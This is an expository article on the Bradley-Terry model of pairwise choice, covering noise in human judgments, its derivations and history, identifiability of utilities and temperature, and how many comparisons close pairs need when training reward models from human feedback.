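# The Bradley-Terry model and human feedback on items of nearly equal utility

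## Noisy comparisons and hidden utilities

The Bradley-Terry model is a statistical model of choices between two items. Each item has a hidden number, its utility, and the chance that a person prefers one item to the other depends only on the difference between their utilities. When the difference is large, people almost always choose the item with the higher utility. As the difference shrinks toward zero, the chance of choosing either item approaches 50%. *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023) lists uses in chess, wine tasting, animal behavior and journal citations. AI developers use the model to turn people's judgments of a chatbot's answers into a training signal.

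### One pair of summaries, two answers

An evaluator, a person who compares two items and says which is better, can give different answers about the same pair. Suppose that on Monday she reads a news article about a flood and two summaries of it. Summary A explains why the levee failed. Summary B leaves that out and gives the number of people who had to move. She picks A. On Thursday, having forgotten her first answer, she sees the same article and summaries and picks B. She may have read both summaries carefully each time.

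Reversals like this are common. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a paper on how chatbots should use what they remember about a user, reports a test in which ten people judged the same pairs of chatbot answers twice, three days apart, without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer as before in 51 of 75 comparisons (68%). They kept their preference in 34 of the 46 cases (74%) where they had first called an answer "much better", and in 17 of the 29 (59%) where they had called it "slightly better". This difference is consistent with choices getting noisier as two answers get closer, but the sample is very small. The gap is about 15 percentage points, with a standard error of about 11 even if all 75 comparisons are treated as independent. The scale also had an "about the same" option, and switching to it counted as a change. Pure guessing would therefore repeat a preference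 less than half the time, so 59% is further from guessing than it looks.

Suppose the evaluator answered the flood question a hundred times, with her memory wiped in between, and picked A 60 times. Her *choice probability* for A over B is then 0.6. The usual explanation is that each summary has a fixed *utility*, a hidden number for how good it is to her, and that something that varies between trials also affects her answer. The utilities are u(A) and u(B), and their difference is d = u(A) − u(B). If u(A) is higher, the 40 picks of B are errors, and her *error rate*, the chance of picking the item with the lower utility, is 0.4.

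A *link function* is the curve that turns d into a choice probability. In models of this kind, it equals one half at d = 0 and rises toward 1 as d grows. The Bradley-Terry model uses the logistic curve, σ(d) = 1/(1 + e^(−d)), which gives a choice probability of 0.52 at d = 0.1, about 0.6 at d = 0.4, and 0.88 at d = 2.

Utilities can't be observed, so an analyst infers them from evaluators' picks by assuming a link function. An "error" is therefore a departure from utilities inferred from the picks themselves. When the utility difference d is 0, neither item is worse, so no pick can be an error, although the choice probability is still one half. Errors are frequent when items are nearly equal, but each one does little harm because an evaluator who picks B by mistake loses only d in utility.

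### What "similar" can mean

"Similar" has at least three meanings in the claim that people choose at random between similar items. Two summaries may be similar because they are about equally good. We call two items of nearly equal utility a *close pair*, even if they differ in other ways. Two summaries may also have *feature similarity*, which means they share features other than quality, such as their wording, their length and the facts they cover. Or people may call two summaries similar because evaluators split almost evenly between them, which means the choice probability is close to one half.

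In the Bradley-Terry model, a close pair always has a choice probability near one half, because the link function depends only on d. This assumption about people can fail. Suppose a third summary copies A word for word but adds one typo. The two are a close pair, since one typo hardly matters, and they share nearly every feature. Yet almost every evaluator who spots the typo will consistently pick the clean copy, because nothing weighs against that single difference. Summaries A and B may be just as close in utility but share much less, so an evaluator has to weigh a cause against a number, and her answers vary when she repeats the comparison.

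An even split can also arise when two items are not close in utility. If half of all evaluators care a lot about causes and the other half care a lot about numbers, a randomly drawn evaluator picks A with probability one half, even though no single evaluator finds the choice hard. Inattention has the same effect, because people who click without reading are as likely to pick a terrible summary as a good one.

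Even when evaluators are careful and share one taste, a choice probability does not determine the distance between two items. Louis Thurstone's *Equally Often Noticed Differences* (1927) gives an example in which judges compare three specimens, P, Q and R, for excellence. Impressions of each specimen scatter around an average. The scatter for Q is 1.5 times that for P, and the scatter for R is 1.5 times that for Q. Q's average is above P's by one unit of P's scatter, and R's is above Q's by one unit of Q's scatter, so the second gap is 1.5 times the first. But judges prefer Q to P and R to Q equally often, in 71% of comparisons, because the scatter grows in proportion to the gap. Inferring distances directly from the percentages would make the two gaps look equal.

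### Why answers vary

In the earlier example of the flood summaries, a hundred evaluators might each see the pair once, with A always on the left, and 60 might pick A. Quite different situations could produce that count.

They might all be like the Monday-and-Thursday evaluator, with the same utilities and a 0.6 probability of choosing A. This is *noise within one evaluator*. If the researcher asked them all again, only about 52% would repeat their answer (0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52), but with enough answers A's lead would become certain.

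Or 60 of them might firmly prefer A and 40 firmly prefer B, and each would give the same answer if asked again. This is *disagreement between evaluators*. More answers would measure the 60–40 split more precisely, but they wouldn't show that the 40 had made a mistake.

Or the two summaries might be equally good to everyone, and each evaluator might pick the one on the left with probability 0.6. This is a *bias*, an error that leans the same way each time. If A is always on the left, ten thousand more answers would only make its false lead look more solid. Swapping the sides would expose the bias, since A would then win about 40% of the time.

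*A Law of Comparative Judgment*, also published in 1927, first states Thurstone's law for one observer who compares the same pair many times (Case I), then extends it to a group whose members each judge a pair once (Case II). Thurstone noted that the extension needs an extra assumption, and thought it safe if the group "is not split in some curious way" by prejudices about particular elements of a specimen. When each evaluator judges each pair once, the data fall under Case II, and the results for a single pair cannot show whether each evaluator's judgment varies or the evaluators form two groups with fixed, opposing preferences.

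Repeated comparisons help measure noise if the researcher designs them for that purpose. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) had people rate pairs of chatbot responses. It measured agreement across annotators on the main pairs and, separately, each annotator's consistency on pairs repeated after a long delay with the two responses in reversed order. Agreement across annotators depended a good deal on the question, with an average rank correlation between two annotators of 0.69 for ratings of form and 0.45 for ratings of meaning. Reversing the order is a useful way to check whether a judgment holds when the layout changes. But when an annotator changes her answer on a reversed repeat, the researcher can't tell from that change alone whether noise or a lean toward one side caused it.

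Two people may judge a comparison differently because of noise or because their preferences differ. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues compared their own judgments of summaries. Two researchers agreed about 65% of the time on the hardest comparisons, where both summaries came from the same model, and about 80% on the easiest, where one summary was a human-written reference. Agreement rose to about 95% in cases they had discussed. This suggests that a fair part of the original disagreement came from details that one of them had missed, and less of it from lasting differences in taste, although colleagues can also persuade each other. Their method for assessing labelers excluded comparisons in which either side was indifferent, so figures of this kind probably overstate agreement on the closest pairs.

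A more basic worry is that some annotators' choices may not reflect any utility. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, cite survey research from the 1960s in which people who answered the same political question months apart gave close to random answers, as though they held no stable opinion. They accept that an annotator who picks A over B in 75% of contexts may have a real, weak preference, and that training on it can be reasonable. But they object that a model with utilities and noise does not distinguish this annotator from one who has no preference and answers to be cooperative, or from one whose answers depend on the wording or the order of presentation. They also think that comparisons with a clear difference in quality are mostly sound. The doubt therefore applies to contested and unfamiliar questions, where near-random choices are weak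 evidence that two answers are equally good.

### From lifted weights to chess tournaments

The idea of measuring something hidden by counting inconsistent answers comes from nineteenth-century psychology. Ernst Weber asked people which of two weights was heavier and found that a typical person could just tell 15 grams from 15.5, or 90 from 93, as Macmillan's *Psychophysics* recounts. Such a step is called a *just noticeable difference*. Gustav Fechner, whose 1860 book many regard as the start of scientific psychology, saw that it is not a sharp boundary. Dzhafarov and Colonius (2011) point out in *The Fechnerian Idea* that his "method of right and wrong cases" rests on the observation that however close two stimuli are, people will sometimes judge the one greater and sometimes the other. A just noticeable difference is therefore set by convention, for instance as the difference at which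 people are right three times in four. People's own reports of what they can perceive are a poor substitute for counting their answers, since the observers who think they can perceive the smallest differences tend to be the worst, according to the summary of Fullerton and Cattell's 1892 experiments in *The Psychophysics of Movement*. Thurstone applied the counting method to qualities that have no physical scale, such as the excellence of handwriting or of children's drawings. He supposed that the impression a specimen makes varies from one occasion to the next along a bell curve, and he computed the distance between two specimens from the proportion of judgments in favor of each.

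The logistic version came from the mathematician Ernst Zermelo, who wanted to rate chess players in tournaments where some pairs had met more often than others. In a paper that later authors date to 1928 or 1929, he gave each player a positive strength and set a player's chance of winning at that player's strength divided by the sum of both players' strengths. According to Glickman's *Introductory note to 1928*, the field then lay mostly dormant for about 25 years, and the people who revived it did not cite Zermelo. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry found the same formula independently in 1952. In a passage quoted in *Was the Rasch model Almost the Zermelo model?*, they advised readers to compare treatments by the logarithms of the strengths, which fall on a linear scale. Those logarithms correspond to the utilities in the flood example. In 1959 R. Duncan Luce derived the formula from an axiom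 about choice, which implies that the odds of picking A over B stay the same whatever other options are available. Thurstone's bell curve and the logistic curve are different link functions, but Hamilton and colleagues note that the two models are usually very similar once fitted to data.

### Why AI developers ask for comparisons

In reinforcement learning, a system learns by trial and error to earn a high reward, and a designer normally writes the rule that computes the reward. That rule is very hard to write for a task like "summarize this well". Reinforcement learning from human feedback, reviewed in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023), learns the rule from people's judgments. In the usual form for language models, evaluators compare pairs of answers, a *reward model* learns to score answers so that the scores predict the evaluators'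 choices, and developers then train the language model to produce answers that score highly. This can work well. OpenAI's *Learning to summarize with human feedback* reports that a model with 1.3 billion parameters trained this way outperformed a model with 12 billion parameters that had learned only from examples. Evaluators could instead give marks out of ten, but one evaluator's 7 may be another's 5, and the same evaluator may mark differently from one day to the next. In a comparison, evaluators only have to choose the better answer, but a single choice doesn't show how much better it is. A reward model has to infer that from frequencies, by treating an answer that wins 90% of its comparisons with a rival as further ahead than one that wins 60%. If evaluators never erred, A would beat B every time whether it was far better or barely better, so repeating the comparison would not reveal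 the size of the difference.

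## The Bradley-Terry formula and the source of its noise

In Zermelo's form, with a positive strength s for each item, the model is:

P(A over B) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B))

If summary A has strength 3 and summary B has strength 2, evaluators pick A in three comparisons out of five. Only the ratio matters, so strengths of 30 and 20 would give the same 60%. Dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by s(A) gives 1 / (1 + s(B)/s(A)). Now write each strength as s = e^u. The ratio s(B)/s(A) becomes e^(−d), and the formula becomes the logistic curve:

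P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−d)) = σ(d)

Strengths of 3 and 2 correspond to utilities of 1.10 and 0.69, which differ by 0.41. In *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*, Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) use the utility form by default and note the advantage that utilities can be any number, while strengths must be positive. In either form, the odds (the chance of picking A divided by the chance of picking B) equal e^d. Each extra unit of utility for A multiplies the odds by about 2.7.

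| Utility difference d | Choice probability σ(d) | Error rate | Straight line 1/2 + d/4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | no worse item | 50% |
| 0.1 | 52.5% | 47.5% | 52.5% |
| 0.5 | 62.2% | 37.8% | 62.5% |
| 1 | 73.1% | 26.9% | 75% |
| 2 | 88.1% | 11.9% | 100% |
| 3 | 95.3% | 4.7% | above 100% |

The last column is an approximation for close pairs. The slope of the logistic curve is σ(d)(1 − σ(d)), which equals 1/4 at d = 0, so the choice probability near zero is about 1/2 + d/4. This approximation is within half a percentage point up to d = 0.5 but is too inaccurate to use by d = 2. For close pairs, the evaluator's edge over a coin toss is therefore roughly proportional to d. Halving the utility difference from 0.1 to 0.05 reduces the edge from 2.5 percentage points to 1.25, which greatly increases the number of comparisons a researcher needs.

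### Constant noise and a shrinking difference

In the Bradley-Terry model, evaluators are equally noisy whether two items are close in utility or far apart. Each item makes an impression on the evaluator, equal to its utility plus a random disturbance, and she picks the item with the larger impression. When A is better by d, she picks B only if the disturbances favor B by more than d. The difference between the two disturbances has a standard deviation of about 1.81 for every pair. A lead of 0.1 is about one eighteenth of that standard deviation, so she picks B nearly half the time. A lead of 3 is 1.65 times the standard deviation, so she picks B about once in 21 comparisons.

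A bathroom scale whose readings vary by a kilogram behaves the same way. It ranks a child and an adult correctly every time but gets two adults of almost equal weight wrong nearly half the time, though its readings vary by the same amount in both cases. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) makes this assumption of constant noise explicit by deriving Bradley-Terry from a more general model. The derivation assumes that the perceived difference follows a logistic distribution centered on the true difference, with a scale of 1 for every pair. Real noise may well vary with the pair, for instance when two texts are so alike that a small flaw in one stands out.

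The average utility that an evaluator loses per comparison is the error rate times d. It is 0.05 at d = 0.1, because each error loses little utility, and 0.14 at d = 3, because errors are rare. It peaks at about 0.28 when d is near 1.3, so the average loss is not greatest on the pairs where evaluators err most often.

### From Gumbel noise to the logistic curve

The logistic curve follows exactly if the disturbances have a *Gumbel distribution*, a bell curve with a longer right tail. It often describes the largest of many random values, such as a river's highest level in a year. The chance that a standard Gumbel disturbance falls below x is exp(−e^(−x)). Hamilton and colleagues give the derivation, which goes back to Thompson and Singh in 1967. With independent disturbances for A and B, it runs as follows.

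1. B's impression is u(B) plus a disturbance. The chance that it falls below some level x is exp(−e^(−(x − u(B)))), which equals exp(−s(B)e^(−x)), since s(B) = e^(u(B)).
2. The probability density of A's impression at x is the slope of the matching curve for A, s(A)e^(−x) exp(−s(A)e^(−x)).
3. A wins at level x if A's impression is there and B's is below it. Multiplying the two expressions gives s(A)e^(−x) exp(−(s(A) + s(B))e^(−x)).
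4. Adding this up over every level x gives the total chance that A wins. The integral of e^(−x) exp(−Se^(−x)) over all x is 1/S, and here S = s(A) + s(B), so the total is s(A) / (s(A) + s(B)).

This is the Bradley-Terry formula. A wins whenever B's disturbance exceeds A's by less than d, so the same calculation shows that the difference between two independent Gumbel disturbances has a logistic distribution. Each disturbance has a skewed distribution, but the skew cancels when one is subtracted from the other.

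Thompson and Singh gave a possible explanation for Gumbel noise in people's impressions. They supposed that an impression results from many small stimuli. If it is their average, the noise is approximately normal. If it is their maximum, so that the most striking detail of a summary decides how good it seems, the noise has one of three extreme-value distributions. The Gumbel is the best known of these, and all three lead to Bradley-Terry. This explanation is hardly evidence about how people read summaries.

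Other kinds of noise give the same formula. If A's impression follows an exponential distribution with average s(A), and B's follows one with average s(B), then A wins with probability s(A) / (s(A) + s(B)). But an exponential variable's standard deviation equals its average, so on this scale the noise grows with the item's strength, much as the scatter grew in Thurstone's three specimens. Taking logarithms of the impressions makes the noise constant in size again. A choice shows only which impression was larger, so stretching the scale in the same way for both impressions changes no choice. The claim that the noise has constant size is therefore about noise measured in utilities, and no set of pairwise choices could show that the mind itself works on that scale.

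### Luce's axiom and maximum entropy

Hamilton and colleagues collect about two dozen derivations of the formula, many of which assume nothing about impressions. Luce's starts with choices from menus of several items and assumes his *choice axiom*, under which the odds of choosing A over B stay the same whatever else is on the menu. Suppose an evaluator choosing among three summaries picks A 45% of the time, B 30% and C 25%. If the researcher withdraws C, the axiom requires the odds of A over B to stay at 45 to 30, so she must pick A 60% of the time. The Bradley-Terry formula follows if we take each item's share of choices from the full menu as its strength. The chance of picking A from any pair is then A's strength divided by the sum of the two strengths.

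*Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality* (Pitis, 2026) derives the exponential in the formula. Suppose the odds of one item over another are a function ψ(d) of only their utility difference d. The odds of A over C equal the odds of A over B times the odds of B over C, so ψ(d₁ + d₂) = ψ(d₁)ψ(d₂). The only increasing functions that turn sums into products are exponentials, so the odds are e^(βd) for some positive β. Pitis also cites Yellott's 1977 result that when independent noise with the same distribution is added to the utilities of three or more options, Luce's axiom holds only if the noise is Gumbel.

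The axiom constrains choices only when there are at least three items. With two, there is nothing to withdraw from the menu, so any increasing link function satisfies it. Pitis points out that people who give feedback on chatbots typically compare two answers at a time, and the axiom then doesn't imply that their choices follow the logistic curve. An analyst who has only pairs must assume directly that odds multiply, a condition that I. J. Good proposed in 1955. If A beats B with odds of 1.5 (60%) and B beats C with odds of 2 (67%), A should beat C with odds of 3 (75%). Equivalently, the logarithms of the odds must sum to zero around any closed loop of items. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) finds that this generally fails when evaluators pay different amounts of attention to different comparisons. The condition fails more severely if preferences run in a circle, as in rock-paper-scissors,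 where no list of utilities can reproduce the choices. Ten items make 45 pairs, each of which could have its own choice probability, but the Bradley-Terry model describes them all with nine free numbers.

Luce's axiom also has a well-known weakness with near-copies. Pitis imagines a system choosing among 11 equally good answers, ten of which are paraphrases of one another. The axiom gives the paraphrases a combined probability of about 91% and the distinct answer about 9%, although in substance there are only two answers. Luce thought the axiom suited simple decisions, and in complex ones people might first sort the options into categories.

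The *maximum-entropy* argument uses neither impressions nor menus. Suppose three summaries are compared in pairs, each pair once per round, and an analyst knows only that on average A wins 1.2 of its two comparisons, B wins 1.0 and C wins 0.8. Many sets of choice probabilities fit these averages. A could beat B, A could beat C, and B could beat C, each 60% of the time, or the three figures could be 50%, 70% and 50%. Entropy measures how uncertain the outcomes are under a given set of probabilities, so choosing the set with the highest entropy adds as little as possible to what the analyst knows. Here that set is about 57%, 63% and 57%.

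Aldous and Kolesnik (2018), in *To stay discovered*, give the general calculation, which they learned from a 1988 paper by Harry Joe. Write p for the chance that A beats B. Maximizing −Σ p log p over all pairs, while holding each item's expected wins fixed, attaches one number λ to each item and leads to

log(p / (1 − p)) = λ(A) − λ(B)

This is the Bradley-Terry model with λ as the utility. The argument supports the formula as a cautious guess from limited data, but it gives no reason to think that evaluators behave this way. Luce doubted that entropy was the right tool for studying choice. Aldous and Kolesnik also note that the same argument works with a different function in place of entropy, which leads to a different link function, the Cauchy curve. They prove that some Bradley-Terry model can match essentially any possible list of average win totals. A model should therefore be tested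 on whether it predicts how often each item beats each particular rival, since reproducing how often each item wins overall is no evidence for it.

### Thurstone's normal noise

Thurstone's model describes impressions the same way but gives them normal noise. The difference between two independent normal disturbances is also normal, so the link function is the cumulative normal curve. If we scale this curve to have the same slope as the logistic curve at d = 0, normal noise gives 62.3% at d = 0.5 and logistic noise gives 62.2%. At d = 1, the figures are 73.5% and 73.1%. For close pairs, no realistic number of comparisons would be enough to distinguish the two curves.

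The normal and logistic curves separate at larger values of d. At d = 3, the normal curve gives 97.0% and the logistic curve 95.3%. At d = 5, the error rate is about 1 in 1,150 under the normal curve and 1 in 150 under the logistic. An upset, in which evaluators pick a much worse item, is therefore much less likely under normal noise, so a few upsets will pull the fitted utilities of the two items closer together than they would under Bradley-Terry.

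Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, say the logistic curve is preferred because it fits data better and is mathematically convenient, citing work on rating players in games. Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, offer evidence against the logistic curve from chatbot answers. They asked five labelers how much they would pay to replace one answer with a better one, and collected over 25,000 values. The distribution of these values had a sharper peak than a logistic distribution, and its tails fell away faster. This is weak evidence about the noise, because the distribution pools pairs with large and small differences in utility, while Bradley-Terry requires only the noise around each pair's own difference to be logistic.

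### Whose noise it is

None of these derivations establishes whether the noise comes from variation within one evaluator or between evaluators. Sun and colleagues set out what an AI developer has to assume for the formula to describe people's annotations of chatbot answers. They first consider the case where the noise comes from drawing an evaluator at random. Each answer to a given prompt has a fixed utility. Each evaluator is deterministic. She adds her own fixed bias for each answer to its utility and picks the answer with the higher total. For every prompt and every pair of answers, the difference between an evaluator's biases for the two answers follows a standard logistic distribution across evaluators.

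"Bias" here means a personal leaning that differs between evaluators, unlike the pull toward the left-hand summary in the flood example, which was the same for everyone. In a large enough group, the personal leanings for and against an answer cancel out, leaving the shared utility.

The assumption about logistic differences holds for every pair of the answers A, B and C if each evaluator's bias for each answer is an independent Gumbel variable of the same scale. This can look inconsistent, because the difference between A and C is the sum of the difference between A and B and the difference between B and C, and the sum of two independent logistic variables isn't logistic. Sun and colleagues reply that the two differences being summed are not independent, because both contain the bias for B.

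They add that the same formula can also be derived from fixed scores and randomness in the comparison itself. In that reading, a single evaluator is noisy, for example because her attention drifts or because she notices a missing fact one day and overlooks it another. The two readings predict the same choice probability for every pair, but they differ when one evaluator judges several pairs. A deterministic evaluator with fixed biases can never pick A over B, B over C and C over A, whereas an evaluator with fresh noise in every comparison sometimes will. "Error" also means something different in each reading. If the noise is within an evaluator, she goes against her own utilities when she picks the lower-utility summary. If the noise lies between deterministic evaluators, her pick is correct by her own utilities and is an error only relative to the group's utility.

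The deterministic reading is not literally true, since people kept their original preference in only 68% of comparisons in the three-day retest of chatbot answers. Purely internal noise is also implausible, because people have lasting differences of taste. Most data probably contain noise from both sources, and their mixture need not be exactly logistic. Independence is also doubtful. For example, an evaluator who loves causal explanations will lean toward every summary that has one, so her biases for those summaries will be correlated.

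Experiments with simulated evaluators can't show whether the Bradley-Terry noise assumption holds for people. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, describe the assumption as standard in learning from human feedback, and they draw the preference labels for their experiments from the formula. This is a reasonable way to test a learning method, but it makes the noise assumption true by construction.

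### The zero point and the temperature

Even if the model were exactly right and the data unlimited, choices would not fully determine the utilities. Adding 5 to every utility leaves every difference, and therefore every choice probability, unchanged, so the zero point has to be set by convention. Fang and colleagues mention two common conventions, which are to make the utilities sum to zero or to set one chosen item's utility to zero. Because the zero point is arbitrary, the utilities can't show whether two flood summaries are both excellent or both dreadful. Choices also leave open how groups of items compare if no comparisons link them. *ResponseRank* (2025) gives the example of a dataset in which people compare poems with poems and code with code, but never a poem with code. Each group then has its own arbitrary zero point, and the choices can't show whether the best poem has higher utility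 than the best program.

The scale of utility is open too. So far the noise has had a standard size. If it is T times as large, the formula becomes

P(A over B) = σ(d/T)

T is called the *temperature*, a name borrowed from physics, where a similar formula describes how particles spread across energy levels at a given temperature. As T approaches zero, the chance that an evaluator picks the better item approaches 100%, and as T grows, that chance falls toward 50% for every pair.

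Suppose an evaluator picks A over B 90% of the time. The odds are 9 to 1, so d/T is log 9, or 2.20. If the temperature doubles and the utilities stay the same, d/T falls to 1.10, the odds fall to 3 to 1, and she picks A 75% of the time. Doubling T takes the square root of the odds on every pair, so a 60% choice probability drops to 55%. Halving d while T stays the same would also turn 90% into 75%, so we can infer the ratio d/T from her choices, but not d and T separately.

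This ambiguity also affects comparisons between people. If Anna picks A 90% of the time and Ben picks it 75% of the time, Anna may care twice as much about the difference, or Ben's choices may be twice as noisy. Pitis observes that no set of axioms determines the temperature, and concludes that any claim about the right temperature is "vacuous without fixing the reward scale".

Analysts get around this by convention. Many set T to 1 and let the utilities absorb it. *The Missing Coefficients* (2026) describes a person's utility as a weighted combination of several rewards and requires the weights to add up to one. If the comparisons vary enough, the choices then determine both the weights and a temperature, which allows some people to be more consistent than others. But the temperature depends on the units chosen for the rewards, so it is still not an absolute measure of anyone's noise. Changes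 in temperature are easier to interpret. If a tired evaluator's odds on every pair fall to the square root of their value when she was fresh, we can reasonably say that her noise has doubled, if we assume that fatigue did not halve how much she cares.

The difficulty grows when a model includes more hidden causes of choice. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* adds evaluators' attention and their default habits, such as a liking for familiar formats. It concludes that, without further restrictions, many combinations of reward, attention and defaults explain the same choices equally well.

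### How noise reveals preference strength

Inverting the formula gives d/T = log(p / (1 − p)), where p is the share of comparisons that A wins. A 60% share means a difference of 0.41 temperature units, and a 90% share means a difference of 2.20, about five times as large.

The method depends on errors, in which the worse item wins. For two pairs with utility differences of 0.41 and 2.20, the better items win 60% and 90% of comparisons at T = 1. At T = 0.1 they win 98% and practically 100%, and at T = 0.01 both win every time, so the counts no longer show that one difference is about five times the other. Too much noise also obscures this, since at T = 100 the better items win 50.1% and 50.5%. Frequencies measure preference strength well only when the noise is about as large as the utility differences.

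Whitfill and Slocum prove that no algorithm that sees only which of two answers is better can always find the best language model. The labels in their proof are free of error, so they record that A is better but not by how much. If the labels instead had Bradley-Terry noise of the same size on every prompt, and evaluators judged each pair enough times, one could estimate how much better A is from how often they chose it. Whitfill and Slocum doubt this remedy, and give the example of correcting an obvious spelling mistake and correcting dangerous medical advice. Evaluators would choose either correction nearly 100% of the time, so the model would give both improvements equal weight.

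In principle, a large enough sample might separate a 99% choice from a 99.9% one, but the link function matters most at these extremes. Going from 99% to 99.9% adds 2.3 units of utility on the logistic curve and only about 1.2 on a normal curve with the same slope at zero. If the noise is smaller when two texts differ by a single typo, a near-unanimous choice between them reflects low noise more than a large difference in utility. Whitfill and Slocum add the practical objection that preference datasets usually contain only one comparison of any given pair. Since a frequency can't be estimated from one answer, a reward model has to pool answers about different pairs.

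Their alternative is to ask labelers directly how strong their preferences are, using the payments described above. Labelers reported that this took 6% to 10% longer per item. A model trained on the payments predicted payments it had not seen with about 56% less squared error than a model trained on choices alone. Some of that advantage is unsurprising, since only the first model had learned from payments. But the gap would probably be smaller if choices combined with the Bradley-Terry formula already captured preference strength accurately.

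## How many comparisons a close pair needs

The flood summaries were fairly easy to rank. The evaluator picked A with probability 0.6, so the majority of a hundred independent answers would favor A about 97% of the time. Pairs closer in utility need far more answers to be ranked as reliably.

Suppose A is the better item and evaluators pick it with probability p. Out of n independent answers, A gets np on average, which is n(p − 1/2) more than half. The count has a standard deviation of √(np(1 − p)). For large n it follows a bell curve, so 95% of the time it stays above its average minus 1.645 standard deviations. The majority is therefore right with 95% probability when the lead n(p − 1/2) equals 1.645 standard deviations. Solving for n gives

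n ≈ 1.645² p(1 − p) / (p − 1/2)²

| Utility difference d | Choice probability p | Answers for a 95% reliable majority | Fisher information of one answer | Expected utility lost in one choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 51.2% | 4,330 | 0.250 | 0.024 |
| 0.1 | 52.5% | 1,080 | 0.249 | 0.048 |
| 0.5 | 62.2% | 42 | 0.235 | 0.189 |
| 1 | 73.1% | 10 | 0.197 | 0.269 |
| 2 | 88.1% | 2 | 0.105 | 0.238 |

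The normal approximation is rough when n is small. An exact binomial calculation gives 11 answers at d = 1 and 3 at d = 2. The last two columns are for the arguments below.

When the utility difference d is small, p(1 − p) is about 1/4 and p − 1/2 is about d/4, so the number of answers needed, n, is about 10.8/d². Halving d quadruples n, because it halves p − 1/2, while the random variation in the evaluators' vote share falls only as 1/√n. At a temperature T other than 1, d/T replaces d, so doubling T also quadruples n.

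The calculation assumes independent answers. If the noise comes from lasting differences between evaluators, a researcher needs 1,080 different people, because asking the same person again adds no information. One evaluator can answer repeatedly if the noise comes from variation in her own judgments, but she has to judge the pair each time without remembering her last answer.

A better learning algorithm can't get around this if every available pair is close. In *Learning Linear Utility Functions From Pairwise Comparison Queries*, Ge, Juba and Vorobeychik (2024) imagine a source that keeps supplying the same very close pair. Finding the better item is then equivalent to finding which side a slightly biased coin favors. They conclude that no method can learn efficiently from every source of pairs, and their proof covers any link function that passes smoothly through one half, including Thurstone's.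 Efficient learning is possible if the source spreads its pairs out enough that only a limited share are nearly tied.

### Why close pairs still carry the most information

*Fisher information* measures how much one observation says about an unknown number. For a choice between two items, it is the average squared slope of the log-probability of the answer, as d varies. If the evaluator picks A, the log-probability is log σ(d), whose slope is 1 − p. If she picks B, the slope is −p. Weighting the squares by how often each answer occurs gives

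p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p² = p(1 − p)

The Fisher information that one comparison gives about the utility difference d is largest at d = 0, where it equals 1/4. A comparison of a close pair therefore gives more than five times as much information about d as a comparison of a pair with d = 3, although the order of the close pair is much harder to determine.

A close pair gives more Fisher information per comparison but takes more comparisons to order, because Fisher information concerns the size of d and the order depends only on its sign. After n answers, the estimate of d has a standard error of about 1/√(np(1 − p)). With 100 answers, that is 0.20 at d = 0.1 and 0.47 at d = 3. The estimate for the close pair is more than twice as precise, but an error of 0.2 can easily make the estimate negative when d is 0.1, while an error of 0.47 leaves it well above zero when d is 3. For a large difference,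 the estimate depends on the few answers that favor the worse item, about 5 in 100 at d = 3 and 2 in 100 at d = 4.

The percentage error in d is smallest near d = 2.4, where the better item wins about 92% of the time, so a researcher who cares about that error should prefer pairs that are neither close nor lopsided.

### What a mistake costs

The expected loss from a single choice is the error rate times d, or d/(1 + e^d). The loss is zero at d = 0. Setting its slope to zero gives e^d(d − 1) = 1, so the loss peaks at about 0.28 when d ≈ 1.28.

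If a researcher collects n answers on a pair and chooses the item the majority prefers, the expected loss is at most about 0.34/√n, whatever the utility difference. With 100 answers, the maximum is about 0.034, which occurs at a utility difference of about 0.15. A researcher who only wants to choose well therefore doesn't need to determine which item is better in the closest pairs.

Small errors can add up, however, when many of them go in the same direction. Suppose an editor revises a summary a hundred times, and each revision makes it a little longer and 0.1 units worse. Without bias, she would reject just over half of these revisions, and she would be slightly more likely to accept a revision that improved the summary. But if her preference for length adds 3.1 units to the appeal of every longer version, she will accept about 95 of the revisions, and the final summary will be about 9.5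 units worse than the original. No single revision does much harm, but a reader without that preference would almost certainly choose the original over the final version.

A wrong choice between items that look close can also lose a lot of utility when the noise is large. In the general formula the worst expected loss is 0.28T, where T is the evaluator's temperature, so a hurried evaluator with a temperature of 10 can lose an expected 2.8 units on a pair that looks close in her answers. An evaluator who lacks the knowledge to judge two pieces of medical advice could split her choices 55 to 45 even though one is far more dangerous.

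### Sorting under noise

A researcher with many items to rank can avoid most of the comparisons by not insisting on the correct order for the closest pairs. *Just Sort It! A Simple and Effective Approach to Active Preference Learning* (Maystre and Grossglauser, 2017) studies Quicksort, a standard sorting procedure, when answers have Bradley-Terry noise. Quicksort picks an item at random, compares every other item with it, and separates the items that win from those that lose. It then does the same within each group until every item has a place. It never compares a pair twice, and for 1,000 items it uses on the order of 10,000 of the nearly 500,000 possible comparisons.

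One wrong answer here puts an item in the wrong group for good, but Maystre and Grossglauser prove that the damage is limited. The total number of places by which items miss their true ranks is at most twice the sum, over all wrong answers, of the distance in rank between the two items compared. Under Bradley-Terry noise, wrong answers are common only between items of similar utility. If utilities are spread fairly evenly, these items are near neighbors in rank, so the total displacement grows only in proportion to the number of items. No method that compares each pair at most once can improve on this by more than a constant factor.

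Sorting n items repeatedly and combining the results puts all but a vanishing fraction of them in exactly the right position. This takes a number of comparisons that grows as n(log n)⁶, whereas comparing pairs drawn at random takes a number that grows as n². If we ignore constants, the first is smaller only when n is in the tens of millions or more, so the practical case for sorting rests on experiments.

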